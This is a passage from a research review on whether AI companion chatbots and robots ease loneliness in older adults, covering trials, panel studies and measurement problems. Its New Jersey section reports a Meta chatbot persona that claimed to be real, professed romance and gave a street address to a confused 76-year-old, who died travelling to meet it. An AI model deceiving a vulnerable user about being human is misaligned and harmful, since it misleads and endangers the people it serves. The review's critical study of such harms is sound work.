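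The scoping review also summarises a follow-up with a robot running on GPT-4o. Users got faster replies and found the robot easier to use and more natural, but their ratings of it as a companion changed little. The first robot may therefore have lacked something people wanted besides fluency.

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design studied Ami Chat, an LLM chatbot that speaks in short colloquial phrases and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. According to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026), 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried it and then answered questions about whether they would use a social chatbot in daily life. People who found its replies genuine and the exchange close to a chat with a friend were more willing, while those who thought it more human-like were less willing.

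The magazine's headline overstates the study's findings. Everyone tried the same chatbot, so the researchers compared people's perceptions of one design and did not test a human-like design against a plain one. Those who found Ami Chat eerily human may have been warier of technology in general. Willingness to use a chatbot after a trial is also a weak predictor of use months later. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a companion must seem human to be welcome.

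The Singapore study also found that people who rated their health as poorer were more eager to use the chatbot, mainly if they had low life satisfaction or trouble concentrating. The opposite pattern of uptake would be needed to explain away the Guangzhou result. If unhappy people adopt companions first, a later survey could find users lonelier than non-users even if the companions had helped them.

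### Attachment, boredom and the end of a service

Attachment seems to grow over months. Lee and colleagues followed Hyodol users, including older adults, people with disabilities and middle-aged men, for eight months. Between the fifth and seventh months, users began to worry about the doll's wellbeing and ask how it felt. Older users gave it affectionate nicknames and greeted it in set ways, while the middle-aged men were more inclined to test it, for instance by asking whether it had money for them.

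By the eighth month some participants were talking to the doll less often, although their conversations seemed deeper and more natural. It would be impossible to tell from usage logs alone whether such a drop meant boredom or a comfortable relationship that needed less talk. Lee and colleagues also measured loneliness at the start, after four months and after eight. It moved in different directions for different people, even as the relationship with the doll deepened. Growing fond of a companion is therefore not the same as becoming less lonely, and makers cannot treat affection as proof of benefit.

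*Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* reports a four-month pilot of the Hyodol doll and compares people who kept it with people who returned it. According to the paper, most earlier work had recorded only first impressions. The doll's appearance, its manner of speaking and people's prior expectations influenced whether they took to it.

Less is known about what happens when a service stops. Jo and colleagues spoke to CareCall users in Seoul who knew that their pilot would end within a month, but it was still running at the time. Baycrest planned to question participants in its ElliQ trial two months after the robot had gone, but has posted no results. The Guangzhou survey included a statement about how people felt when their app was unavailable, which is closer to the question, but losing a connection for an hour is different from losing a service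 because its pilot ran out of money. The people who agreed most strongly with that statement are presumably most at risk. Chen and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure distress during interruptions.

None of the studies described here covers the death of a user, which must be common, since the average user of some services is over 80. An agency that lends out robots has to decide whether to wipe one before passing it on. Relatives may want to keep a doll that their mother talked to every day, or to hear what she told it, though she may have said things about them that she never meant them to hear. Providers could settle this in advance by asking users, in the contract, who, if anyone, may have the recordings.

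### A death in New Jersey

One family did read a relative's conversations after his death. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a woman in New York who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. Hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and the full transcript of the chats.

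Wongbandue had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. In chats totalling only about a thousand words, he told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. He suggested early on that it visit him, but he never asked for romance. The chatbot professed feelings for him and proposed coming to New Jersey that weekend. When he offered to travel instead and repeatedly asked whether it was real, it insisted that it was and gave him a street address and a door code.

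His wife, daughter and son all tried to stop him, and the son called the police, who said they could not keep him at home. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stood in small type under the persona's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic.

The main facts are well supported. Reuters had the transcript, and the death certificate lists neck injuries as the cause. Meta confirmed that an internal policy document was genuine, and the document did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet. Meta declined to comment on the death, and the local police did not answer questions. Wongbandue's state of mind is known only from his relatives and his own garbled messages.

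OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, calls the death a direct consequence of the chatbot's outputs. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated" and adds no new evidence, so it does not independently confirm the account. "Direct" is also too strong, because a confused man can fall on any evening walk. But he would not have been rushing to that train without the invitation, and his daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. It is fair to call the chatbot's messages a contributing cause.

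A single case can show that such harm is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many confused older people have had similar chats and stayed at home. Trials are poorly suited to measuring rare harms. If researchers place companions in 300 homes and nobody comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, since the upper 95% limit after no events is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. Among the 30,000 people on Naver's calls, that rate would mean 300 cases. People like Wongbandue are also missing from much of the research. The review of 17 studies covered older people without cognitive impairment, and the Guangzhou survey included only people who could consent and answer for themselves.

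Case reports are also more likely to capture sudden harm than gradual harm. If a man slowly stops going to his card game because chatting with a bot in the evening is easier, there is no event for a reporter to cover. The cheerful press profiles of ElliQ's owners have a similar limit, since reporters seldom write about people who stopped using the robot.

Wongbandue's case is stronger evidence about a romantic persona on a social network than about companions in general. CareCall's developers had met a milder form of the same fault by 2022, when their model kept inviting users to go hiking or to karaoke with it. They feared that this would confuse people, so they trained the model to give such invitations less often and to decline similar suggestions from users, though they admitted that they could not control it perfectly. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting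 dates to a Reuters reporter, and Meta had not changed the rules that allowed romantic role-play with adults.

New York and Maine now require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person. In New York the notice must appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's chat already opened with a notice, and a rule against the chatbot claiming to be real when he asked would probably have helped him more.

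## Longer experiments and panel studies in adults of all ages

Studies of LLM users of all ages are much larger than studies of older users, and often longer. Researchers in France asked thousands of adults to have personal conversations with AI every day for a month, and other teams have followed groups of adults for a year. Several of these studies also measure contact with other people, which research on older users rarely does.

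The drawback of these studies is that most participants were students or signed up through online panels that attract younger adults. Reported average ages range from 29 to 40, and people over 60 probably make up less than 5% of most samples. The French trial is the likely exception.

### Relief within a single conversation

Companion chatbots show their best results over the shortest periods. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a conversation with a chatbot. The team built the chatbot on GPT-3, an early LLM, and gave it a caring persona, a typing indicator and a memory of the last 40 messages, according to Sasin's summary of a talk by De Freitas, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). The team recruited adults of all ages online, according to Stanford Social Innovation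 Review.

In one experiment, some participants had a single session with the companion chatbot, while others talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Loneliness fell about as much after talking to the chatbot as after talking to a person, and more than after watching videos. The chatbot helped more than participants had expected. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* reports that in another experiment, talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day relieved people's loneliness throughout the week. The researchers also compared the caring chatbot with a plain assistant and with a bot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than how well the chatbot conversed.

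People who rate their loneliness twice in quick succession can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. In a final experiment, the team therefore asked about loneliness only after the conversation, and still found the benefit.

A chatbot can relieve loneliness each day without reducing it over time. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 60 out of 100 every evening before talking to the companion and at 50 afterwards. A week of data would show a reliable 10-point benefit but no lasting change. Sasin reports that the relief was temporary unless people kept using the chatbot, and that lonelier people gained more. Regression to the mean could also produce the second finding, because people with the highest loneliness scores tend to score lower when measured again.

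### Daily conversations for several weeks

Trials that last a few weeks and compare a chatbot with another activity have not found the same benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 (average 34) to text with Replika, a commercial companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and sent in screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health scale covering relationships and belonging.

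The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, the size that Murayama and Takase found in Tokyo.

The only difference between the groups was that the Replika users felt a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week and again after two (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The chatbot may have made people want more company, as the supplement view predicts, or left them unsatisfied. The trial did not show which, and the users' social health stayed the same.

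Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had done more to improve their relationships with family and friends. But they did not score differently on the social health scale, so their reports are weak evidence that these relationships had changed. Some participants even attributed a mind to the word games, and those who did so more strongly tended to report larger social effects from the games.

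In a Canadian experiment, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely on the UCLA scale, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

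Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the paired students first met in person, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. Most participants were also not very lonely to begin with. With about 100 students in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a benefit of the chatbot over the journal smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

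Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Several of the researchers were from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Participants were 39.9 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 11.6. If their ages follow a bell curve, about 4% were over 60. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them at random to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. None of the nine resulting groups went without a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

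The version of the chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference to loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, according to the revised paper. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. That analysis compared people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot, which can mislead because the assignment affected how long people used it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.16. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for a voice user, but a text user who spends that long is unusually keen. If keen people tend to be lonelier, voice looks better in this comparison even if it has no effect.

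Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes. They were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting loneliness, and they socialised less. Participants' average use ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes a day. Because they chose how much to use it, the result has the same weakness as the Korean comparison of frequent and infrequent smart-speaker users.

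### The French trial

The largest experiment found that holding personal conversations with AI was harmful. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a French sample to hold at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people. Compared with the control group, people in the conversation group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

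The team had set out its methods beforehand in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), which lowers the risk that it picked out the worst-looking results. It measured loneliness with the three-item UCLA scale and a rating from 0 to 10. To measure contact, it asked how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past seven days and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household.

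The researchers planned to have about 4,000 people in each group at the end of the trial, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. That is about 0.6 points on a 20-item UCLA loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10. A trial this large can produce a clear result that is too small for participants to notice. Such a result need not conflict with the null results from the Replika and Sam experiments, which were too small to detect harm of that size.

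The instructions may explain part of the harm. The researchers asked people to talk every day about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns, and had listed rumination as a possible consequence in their plan. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or leave someone less inclined to go out or call somebody. A person who chooses to tell a chatbot about her garden might react differently. The participants also knew what the researchers had asked of them, and they reported their own loneliness and compliance. But the increase in dinners eaten alone is harder to attribute to mood or a wish to please, which makes this the strongest evidence for displacement from any of the experiments.

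### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

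Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). If the standard deviation is 10 points, that is one point on the 20-item UCLA scale, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.9 points, calculated from the p-value. The two-week group also had more in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

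Most of these people (84%) used AI most often for productivity rather than company, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The most likely explanation is that people had been asking AI for small things they used to ask each other for. In the two-week group, 7.7% of the written comments described turning to other people for help or interaction that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or trying out ideas on colleagues. Still, 42.3% described little or no change in social life.

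Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16. This might be a lasting effect of the break, but people in the two-week group also said they were still using AI less than the others. The ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use.

The experiment had other weaknesses. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up for two weeks may want to believe it did them good. But 19% of those who finished the two weeks had broken the ban at some point, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

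The effect did not depend on how much time people spent with AI each day, but it was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Account age was not randomly assigned, so early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

### Confiding in a companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people open up to AI companions. They first released the study as *The Rise of AI Companions*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults once, all users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. Only 6.8% of them, about 77 people, were over 50. A subgroup of 237 also shared transcripts of their chats. The study measured wellbeing as the average of six questions, only one of which asked about loneliness.

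The 12% of users who said that they mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than the others, and the gap widened the more willing people were to confide. Among users with an average willingness to share personal matters, companionship seekers scored 0.28 lower. Among users one standard deviation more willing, the gap was 0.66, and among those one standard deviation less willing it disappeared:

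gap = −0.28 − 0.38 × willingness to confide (in standard deviations from the average)

When the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their chatbots, the link with confiding was weaker and not statistically significant.

Distress could easily explain this pattern. Among the conversations in which people revealed most, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts. People in that state have low wellbeing and a lot to confide, whatever the chatbot does to them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot show which causes which. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore suggests more than the design can support, even with its "may". In Stanford (2026), Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", an appealing short-term fix that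 lacks what people need in the long run. The survey is consistent with that idea but does not test it.

The paper has evidence relevant to the supplement view. Users with fewer close relatives and friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but companionship did not weaken the link between having few ties and having low wellbeing. The researchers' statistical tests favoured no meaningful interaction between companionship and social ties over even a small one. The Guangzhou survey of older adults found that companionship did weaken the link, so the two studies give conflicting evidence on whether people with the fewest ties gain the most.

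### Following the same people for a year

In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*) surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over 12 months. The participants lived in four English-speaking countries (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

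The usual method for such data is a cross-lagged analysis, which estimates two equations:

loneliness at next survey = a₁ + b₁ × loneliness now + c₁ × chatbot use now

chatbot use at next survey = a₂ + b₂ × chatbot use now + c₂ × loneliness now

The *b* terms account for lonely people tending to stay lonely and chatbot users tending to keep using them. The *c* terms are the cross-lags. If c₁ is positive, then of two equally lonely people, the one who uses a chatbot more will tend to be lonelier at the next survey. If c₂ is positive, then of two people who use chatbots equally, the lonelier one will tend to use them more later. Suppose c₁ is 0.2, loneliness is scored from 0 to 10, and use is measured in days per week. If two people both score 5 today, but one never uses a chatbot and the other uses one five days a week, the first equation predicts that the user will score 0.2 × 5 = 1 point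 higher at the next survey.

The equations can produce such a gap even when chatbots have no effect. Suppose Ruth is usually lonely and Mary usually is not. In March, Ruth has a good week and Mary a bad one, so both score 5 for loneliness. By June, each has returned to her usual level, and Ruth is again lonelier than Mary. If usually lonely people also tend to use chatbots, the analysis wrongly attributes Ruth's return to her usual level to her chatbot.

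To avoid this, researchers can subtract each person's own average from her scores and apply the same equations to what is left. They then test whether Ruth is lonelier than usual after a period of using the chatbot more than usual. Lasting differences between Ruth and Mary no longer affect the result. The method needs at least three surveys, because two are too few to separate a person's usual level from her ups and downs. It also cannot remove influences that change over time. If a friend's illness drives Ruth to the chatbot in spring and the friend dies in summer, her use will still seem to predict her loneliness.

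Folk and Dunn found that increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, measured with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The two results suggest a loop in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them somewhat lonelier. But each half of the loop is based on a different questionnaire. A single question picks up passing moods and noise, while a stable scale may change too little within a year to show an effect. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they did not test one prediction fixed in advance. Testing two measures in two directions already takes four tests. If chatbot use and loneliness were unrelated,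 at least one of four independent tests would still be significant about 19% of the time.

In a second year-long study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those 439 were 18 to 66 years old, with an average age of 29. Most of the others had left the website where the researchers recruited them. People who returned had started with lower wellbeing and lighter use than people who did not, and the researchers tried to correct for these differences statistically.

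Use tended to persist and become more personal. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely a year later to use them for companionship and to confide in them. However, 108 of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, about a quarter, had stopped using them altogether.

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start had wellbeing only about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later, and half of that difference was indistinguishable from zero. The subtitle attributes the lower wellbeing to reduced human interaction, and heavier users did spend less time with other people in person at the second survey. But the researchers measured in-person time only at that survey, so their data cannot show that anyone's contact had fallen. The same pattern would appear if heavier users had always spent less time with others.

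### Would the findings hold for a widow of 82?

Nearly everyone in these studies is far younger and has more people to turn to than an 82-year-old widow who lives alone, speaks to her son on Sundays and sees a neighbour on Tuesdays.

One reason to expect better results for the widow is that chatbots can only displace contact that exists. Zhao and colleagues' participants had relatives and coworkers to ask once the AI was gone, and Li's students lived among potential friends. On most evenings the widow's alternative is television or silence, and De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion relieved loneliness more than videos or doing nothing. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the student experiment and co-author of the panel study, told UBC that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told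 *Fortune* that chatbots cannot replace the richness of relationships but still offer older users something.

A German survey gives this view limited support. Researchers in Hamburg questioned nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74 online (Bükow, 2025, *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*). Those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life or current events were often lonelier and more isolated, particularly men and young people. The widow is in neither group, but she is also eight years older than the oldest people surveyed. The pattern may also arise more because lonely people seek out chatbots than because chatbots make people lonely.

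The kind of chatbot matters too. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the sessions that Character.AI users shared, which is very different from talking to a robot that asks about breakfast and plays a quiz. The best evidence about someone like the widow is still the Tokyo trial, whose participants were about her age, although human operators wrote the robot's replies.

The widow's few contacts are also a reason for caution. If her Sunday call gets shorter because she has already told the companion her news, she loses a large part of her week's conversation, whereas a student who skips one chat has dozens left. Practical help may be especially important. Many older parents ring their children about a confusing letter or a television that won't switch on, and then go on to talk about the grandchildren. An app that explains the letter well removes the reason to ring. Zhao and colleagues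 found this kind of displacement among people who used AI mainly for tasks, and it could happen even if the widow never treated the app as a friend.

Li's explanation may also apply especially strongly to her. A woman who looked after a husband for fifty years may miss being needed more than being listened to. The maker of the Hyodol doll had this in mind when she wrote its pleas for attention. However, none of these experiments tested whether a machine that pretends to need care can satisfy the wish to be needed.

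Short-term relief is the finding most likely to carry over to older adults, because both the younger adults studied by De Freitas and colleagues and the older people in Tokyo experienced it. The findings on contact carry over less predictably. An older adult has less contact for a companion chatbot to displace than a student has, but losing any of it would hurt her more. The average effect of 0.10 standard deviations among ChatGPT users is therefore a poor guide to the effect on her, which could be larger or smaller.

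The French data could narrow the question. The researchers planned to compare effects by age group, the oldest being 55 and over, and by how lonely people were at the start. If the sample matched the adult population of France, roughly four in ten participants, or nearly 5,000 people, would be in the oldest group, far more than in any trial of companions for older people. However, most would be in their late fifties, sixties or early seventies, and all would be comfortable enough online to join a survey panel. One of the trial's clearest measures, the number of dinners eaten alone each week, would also not work for the widow. If she already eats all seven alone, the number cannot rise, even if the companion replaces her Sunday call.

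## Why effects that build up over months are hard to measure

The Tokyo trial and the French experiment each lasted four weeks, but an 82-year-old who likes her companion chatbot may keep it for the rest of her life. The effect that matters to her is cumulative and depends on her whole history of use. If each pleasant chat makes her a little less likely to ring anyone, three hundred of them might weaken a friendship.

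### Three courses from the same start

Three hypothetical women illustrate what a short study can miss. Each scores 45 on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and is in touch with relatives 12 times a month. After a month with a companion chatbot, each scores 42.

| Course | Measure | Start | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting benefit | Loneliness | 45 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
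| | Family contacts a month | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Benefit that fades | Loneliness | 45 | 42 | 44 | 45 |
| | Family contacts a month | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Benefit that turns into harm | Loneliness | 45 | 42 | 44 | 49 |
| | Family contacts a month | 12 | 11 | 8 | 4 |

The woman whose benefit lasts used to spend her evenings without conversation, and the companion still provides it. The woman whose benefit fades enjoyed the novelty of the companion. The woman who is harmed got used to telling the companion her news and rang her children less, and they began to ring her less too.

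A four-week study would end at about one month, when all three women's loneliness scores have improved by 3 points. One woman has lost a family contact by then, but a change that small would be hard to detect, since the Tokyo trial's estimate of contact was uncertain by almost eight contacts a month in either direction. A six-month study that measured only loneliness could not distinguish the fading course from the harmful one, because both scores are 44 at that point.

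*Likable or Intelligent?* (2025), an eight-week comparison of a robot and an on-screen character in older people's homes, cites evidence that enthusiasm for such devices can drop within the first week. It also cites a definition of long-term use as use that continues after the novelty wears off, which may take days or months depending on the person. In an earlier study of the Hyodol doll, users were less depressed after three months, but the improvement was no longer evident after six.

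Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, followed people for much longer. Five Japanese women aged 85 to 90, all living alone with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, kept a small talking robot called RoBoHoN at home. The researchers write that the early fall in loneliness did not last, but their published scores look better than that. The women's average on the UCLA loneliness scale was 43.2 at the start, 36.0 after four months and 37.4 after 18 months, when all five scored lower than they had at the start. One woman's scores do fit the researchers' description, falling from 51 to 39 in eight months and then rising to 48.

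The average fall is still weak evidence of a lasting benefit. The study had no control group and overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The women had also had the robot earlier, for two to five months, and the researchers took it away two months before the 18-month period began. If they missed it, their starting scores were higher as a result.

### How much a score varies by itself

A questionnaire score contains error. A person may misread a question, hesitate between "rarely" and "sometimes", or answer just after a quarrel. Researchers can estimate the typical size of this error from the spread of scores and the scale's reliability, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). In the Tokyo trial, the robot group's starting scores had a standard deviation of 9.8, and the scale's internal consistency was 0.91:

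error of one score = 9.8 × √(1 − 0.91) = 2.9 points

Judging a change takes two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 4.2 points. The smallest detectable change is the amount that error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 2.9 ≈ 8 points

A woman who scores 41 one month and 35 the next may not have changed at all, because measurement error could account for the difference. The robot's average effect was 3.1 points. A trial can detect that because individual errors largely cancel out in an average of 34 people, but nobody could tell which women the robot had helped.

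The 8-point figure uses internal consistency in place of retest reliability, which the formula calls for but the Tokyo trial did not report. Internal consistency describes how well a person's answers to the 20 questions agree with one another at a single sitting. Retest reliability describes how well the same person's scores agree on two occasions when her loneliness has not changed. Internal consistency misses the effect of a bad night, which shifts all 20 answers together. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, an analysis of a trial of online therapy, makes the same substitution and counts a fall of roughly 2.7 to 2.9 points on a nine-item scale as a reliable improvement.

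The Tokyo waiting group, which had no robot, lets us check the threshold without a reliability figure. Individual changes in this group over four weeks had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so about 95% of such changes would lie within 9 points of the average. A threshold of 8 is therefore about right for a month, and perhaps slightly low.

A person's loneliness score varies more over a year. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), which introduced the current version of the scale, reports an internal consistency of 0.89 to 0.94 but a correlation of only 0.73 between scores a year apart. Using 0.73 in the same formula raises the threshold from 8 to 14 points. This overstates the error, since some people really did become more or less lonely during the year. But a researcher measuring a companion chatbot's effect has to treat those real changes as noise too, unless she can account for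 them.

The three-item scale that large surveys use is even coarser. Chen and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.70 in Guangzhou, with a standard deviation of 1.67. At that level of precision, one person's score would have to change by about 2.6 points to be distinguishable from measurement error, which means 3 points in practice because scores are whole numbers. The scale runs only from 3 to 9.

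Gradual harm is hard to spot in an individual. If a companion made someone lonelier by half a point a month, the change would take 16 months to reach the 8-point threshold. Until then, a social worker who tested that person every month would see mostly noise.

The choice of participants can also hide a benefit, because people who report little loneliness or depression at the start have little room to improve, however long the study lasts. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions*, questioned 19 residents of independent and assisted living three times over six months while they had a robotic pet. The residents reported little loneliness or depression at first, and neither decreased.

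### People who leave the study

The Tokyo trial lost five of its 73 participants in four weeks. At that rate, about 29 would remain after a year. Dropout usually slows after the first weeks, so more might stay, but a study of people in their eighties will still lose some to illness and death. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a review of robots for people with memory problems, describes a three-month programme in which several participants died or left the unit while others joined late.

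People who drop out of a study differ from those who stay. Most of the Character.AI users who dropped out of Zhang and colleagues' study had left the website where they were recruited. An 84-year-old is more likely than those users to drop out because of a stroke, which may also have made her lonelier. If researchers average only the remaining participants at each survey, the group can seem to grow less lonely just because its loneliest members have dropped out.

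Death and a move to a care home are competing events, which prevent researchers from observing the outcome they set out to measure. Statistical methods for missing questionnaires estimate what a person would have answered, which makes sense if she was on holiday but not if she had died.

A helpful companion can look harmful if people leave the study when they move into a care home. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 20 frail members who score 55 for loneliness and 80 others who score 42. The companion changes nobody's loneliness, but its reminders help frail people manage at home. Over a year, 15 frail people in the control group move into care and leave the study, compared with five in the companion group. Those who remain average 42.8 in the control group and 44.1 in the companion group. The companion seems to have made people lonelier by 1.3 points, but the difference arises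 only because more frail people stayed in the companion group.

### Bereavement, illness and failing memory

Randomisation balances bereavements between groups on average, but in a small trial they can easily be split unevenly, and a longer trial will have more of them. In the Guangzhou survey, 17.8% of respondents had been bereaved in the past year. At that rate, a trial the size of Tokyo's would have about one bereavement across both groups in four weeks, but about six in each group in a year. Recently bereaved people in Guangzhou scored 0.86 points higher on the three-item loneliness scale, equivalent to about 5 points on the 20-item one. If by chance one group of 34 had nine bereavements and the other had three, that alone would make the groups differ by about 0.9 points, more than a quarter of the Tokyo effect.

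Much else changed in the lives of the five women with RoBoHoN over 18 months. One woman's depression score rose from 6 to 11 out of 15 while she used the robot every day, and her clinicians attributed the rise to worsening kidney disease. Another became more depressed amid friction with people at her day centre. A third woman's loneliness score fell from 34 to 26, but over the same period she went to day care more often and her family visited more. From questionnaire scores alone, all these changes could have been mistaken for effects of the robot.

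Failing memory affects both a person's loneliness and her account of it. A woman who forgets that her son came on Sunday may feel neglected, and will under-report his visits. She may also answer the questionnaire less consistently, which adds error to each score. Researchers can exclude people with dementia at the start, but in a study of people over 80 some will develop it before the end.

### When "lonely" changes its meaning

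People can also change what they mean by their answers. Pereira (2026), in *I Am Not Lonely; I Am Just No Longer Needed*, interviewed 32 men aged 60 to 83 in Lisbon several times over a few months and asked them to keep diaries in between. At the first interview, 19 did not consider themselves lonely. A 72-year-old widower in the study also initially rejected the word because he did not want it attached to him. By the last interview, he said he was lonely at times, especially at night, and that admitting it did not mean he could not manage his life. Pereira interprets this as a change in how the man understood his situation, since nothing suggested that he felt worse. A questionnaire asking "How lonely are you?" would have recorded it as an increase in loneliness.

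Questions that avoid the word "lonely", such as how often a person lacks companionship, reduce this problem but do not remove it, because people also change the standard by which they judge their lives. Researchers call this response shift, and it is best documented among patients. In ten of the 14 studies covered by *Response shifting*, patients appeared to have reset their standards, for instance by comparing themselves with people in poorer health or by lowering their expectations to avoid disappointment.

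Loneliness is by definition a gap between the relationships people want and the ones they have, so it can shrink because they come to expect less. *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness* (Akhter-Khan, Prina and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what older people expect of their relationships. Suppose a man hopes for seven good conversations a week with his family and has three. After a year with a companion chatbot, he hopes for two and has one. The gap has shrunk from four to one, so he reports less loneliness. A loneliness scale would record this as a benefit, even though the chatbot has displaced two of his three weekly conversations with family.

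Expectations could also rise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a companion that is always available and attends only to the user may make the give and take of human relationships seem tiring. A user who came to expect that much attention from her friends would feel lonelier even if they treated her as before.

Asking people to look back does not solve this problem. *Predictors of loneliness onset and maintenance in European older adults*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, compared people's own accounts of how their loneliness had changed with their answers in successive surveys. Of those whose survey answers showed rising loneliness, 42.5% said it had increased, but so did 36.0% of those whose answers were stable. The changes people remembered were barely related to the changes in their answers, which is a reason to distrust any survey that asks users whether a companion has made them less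 lonely.

### Use that follows loneliness

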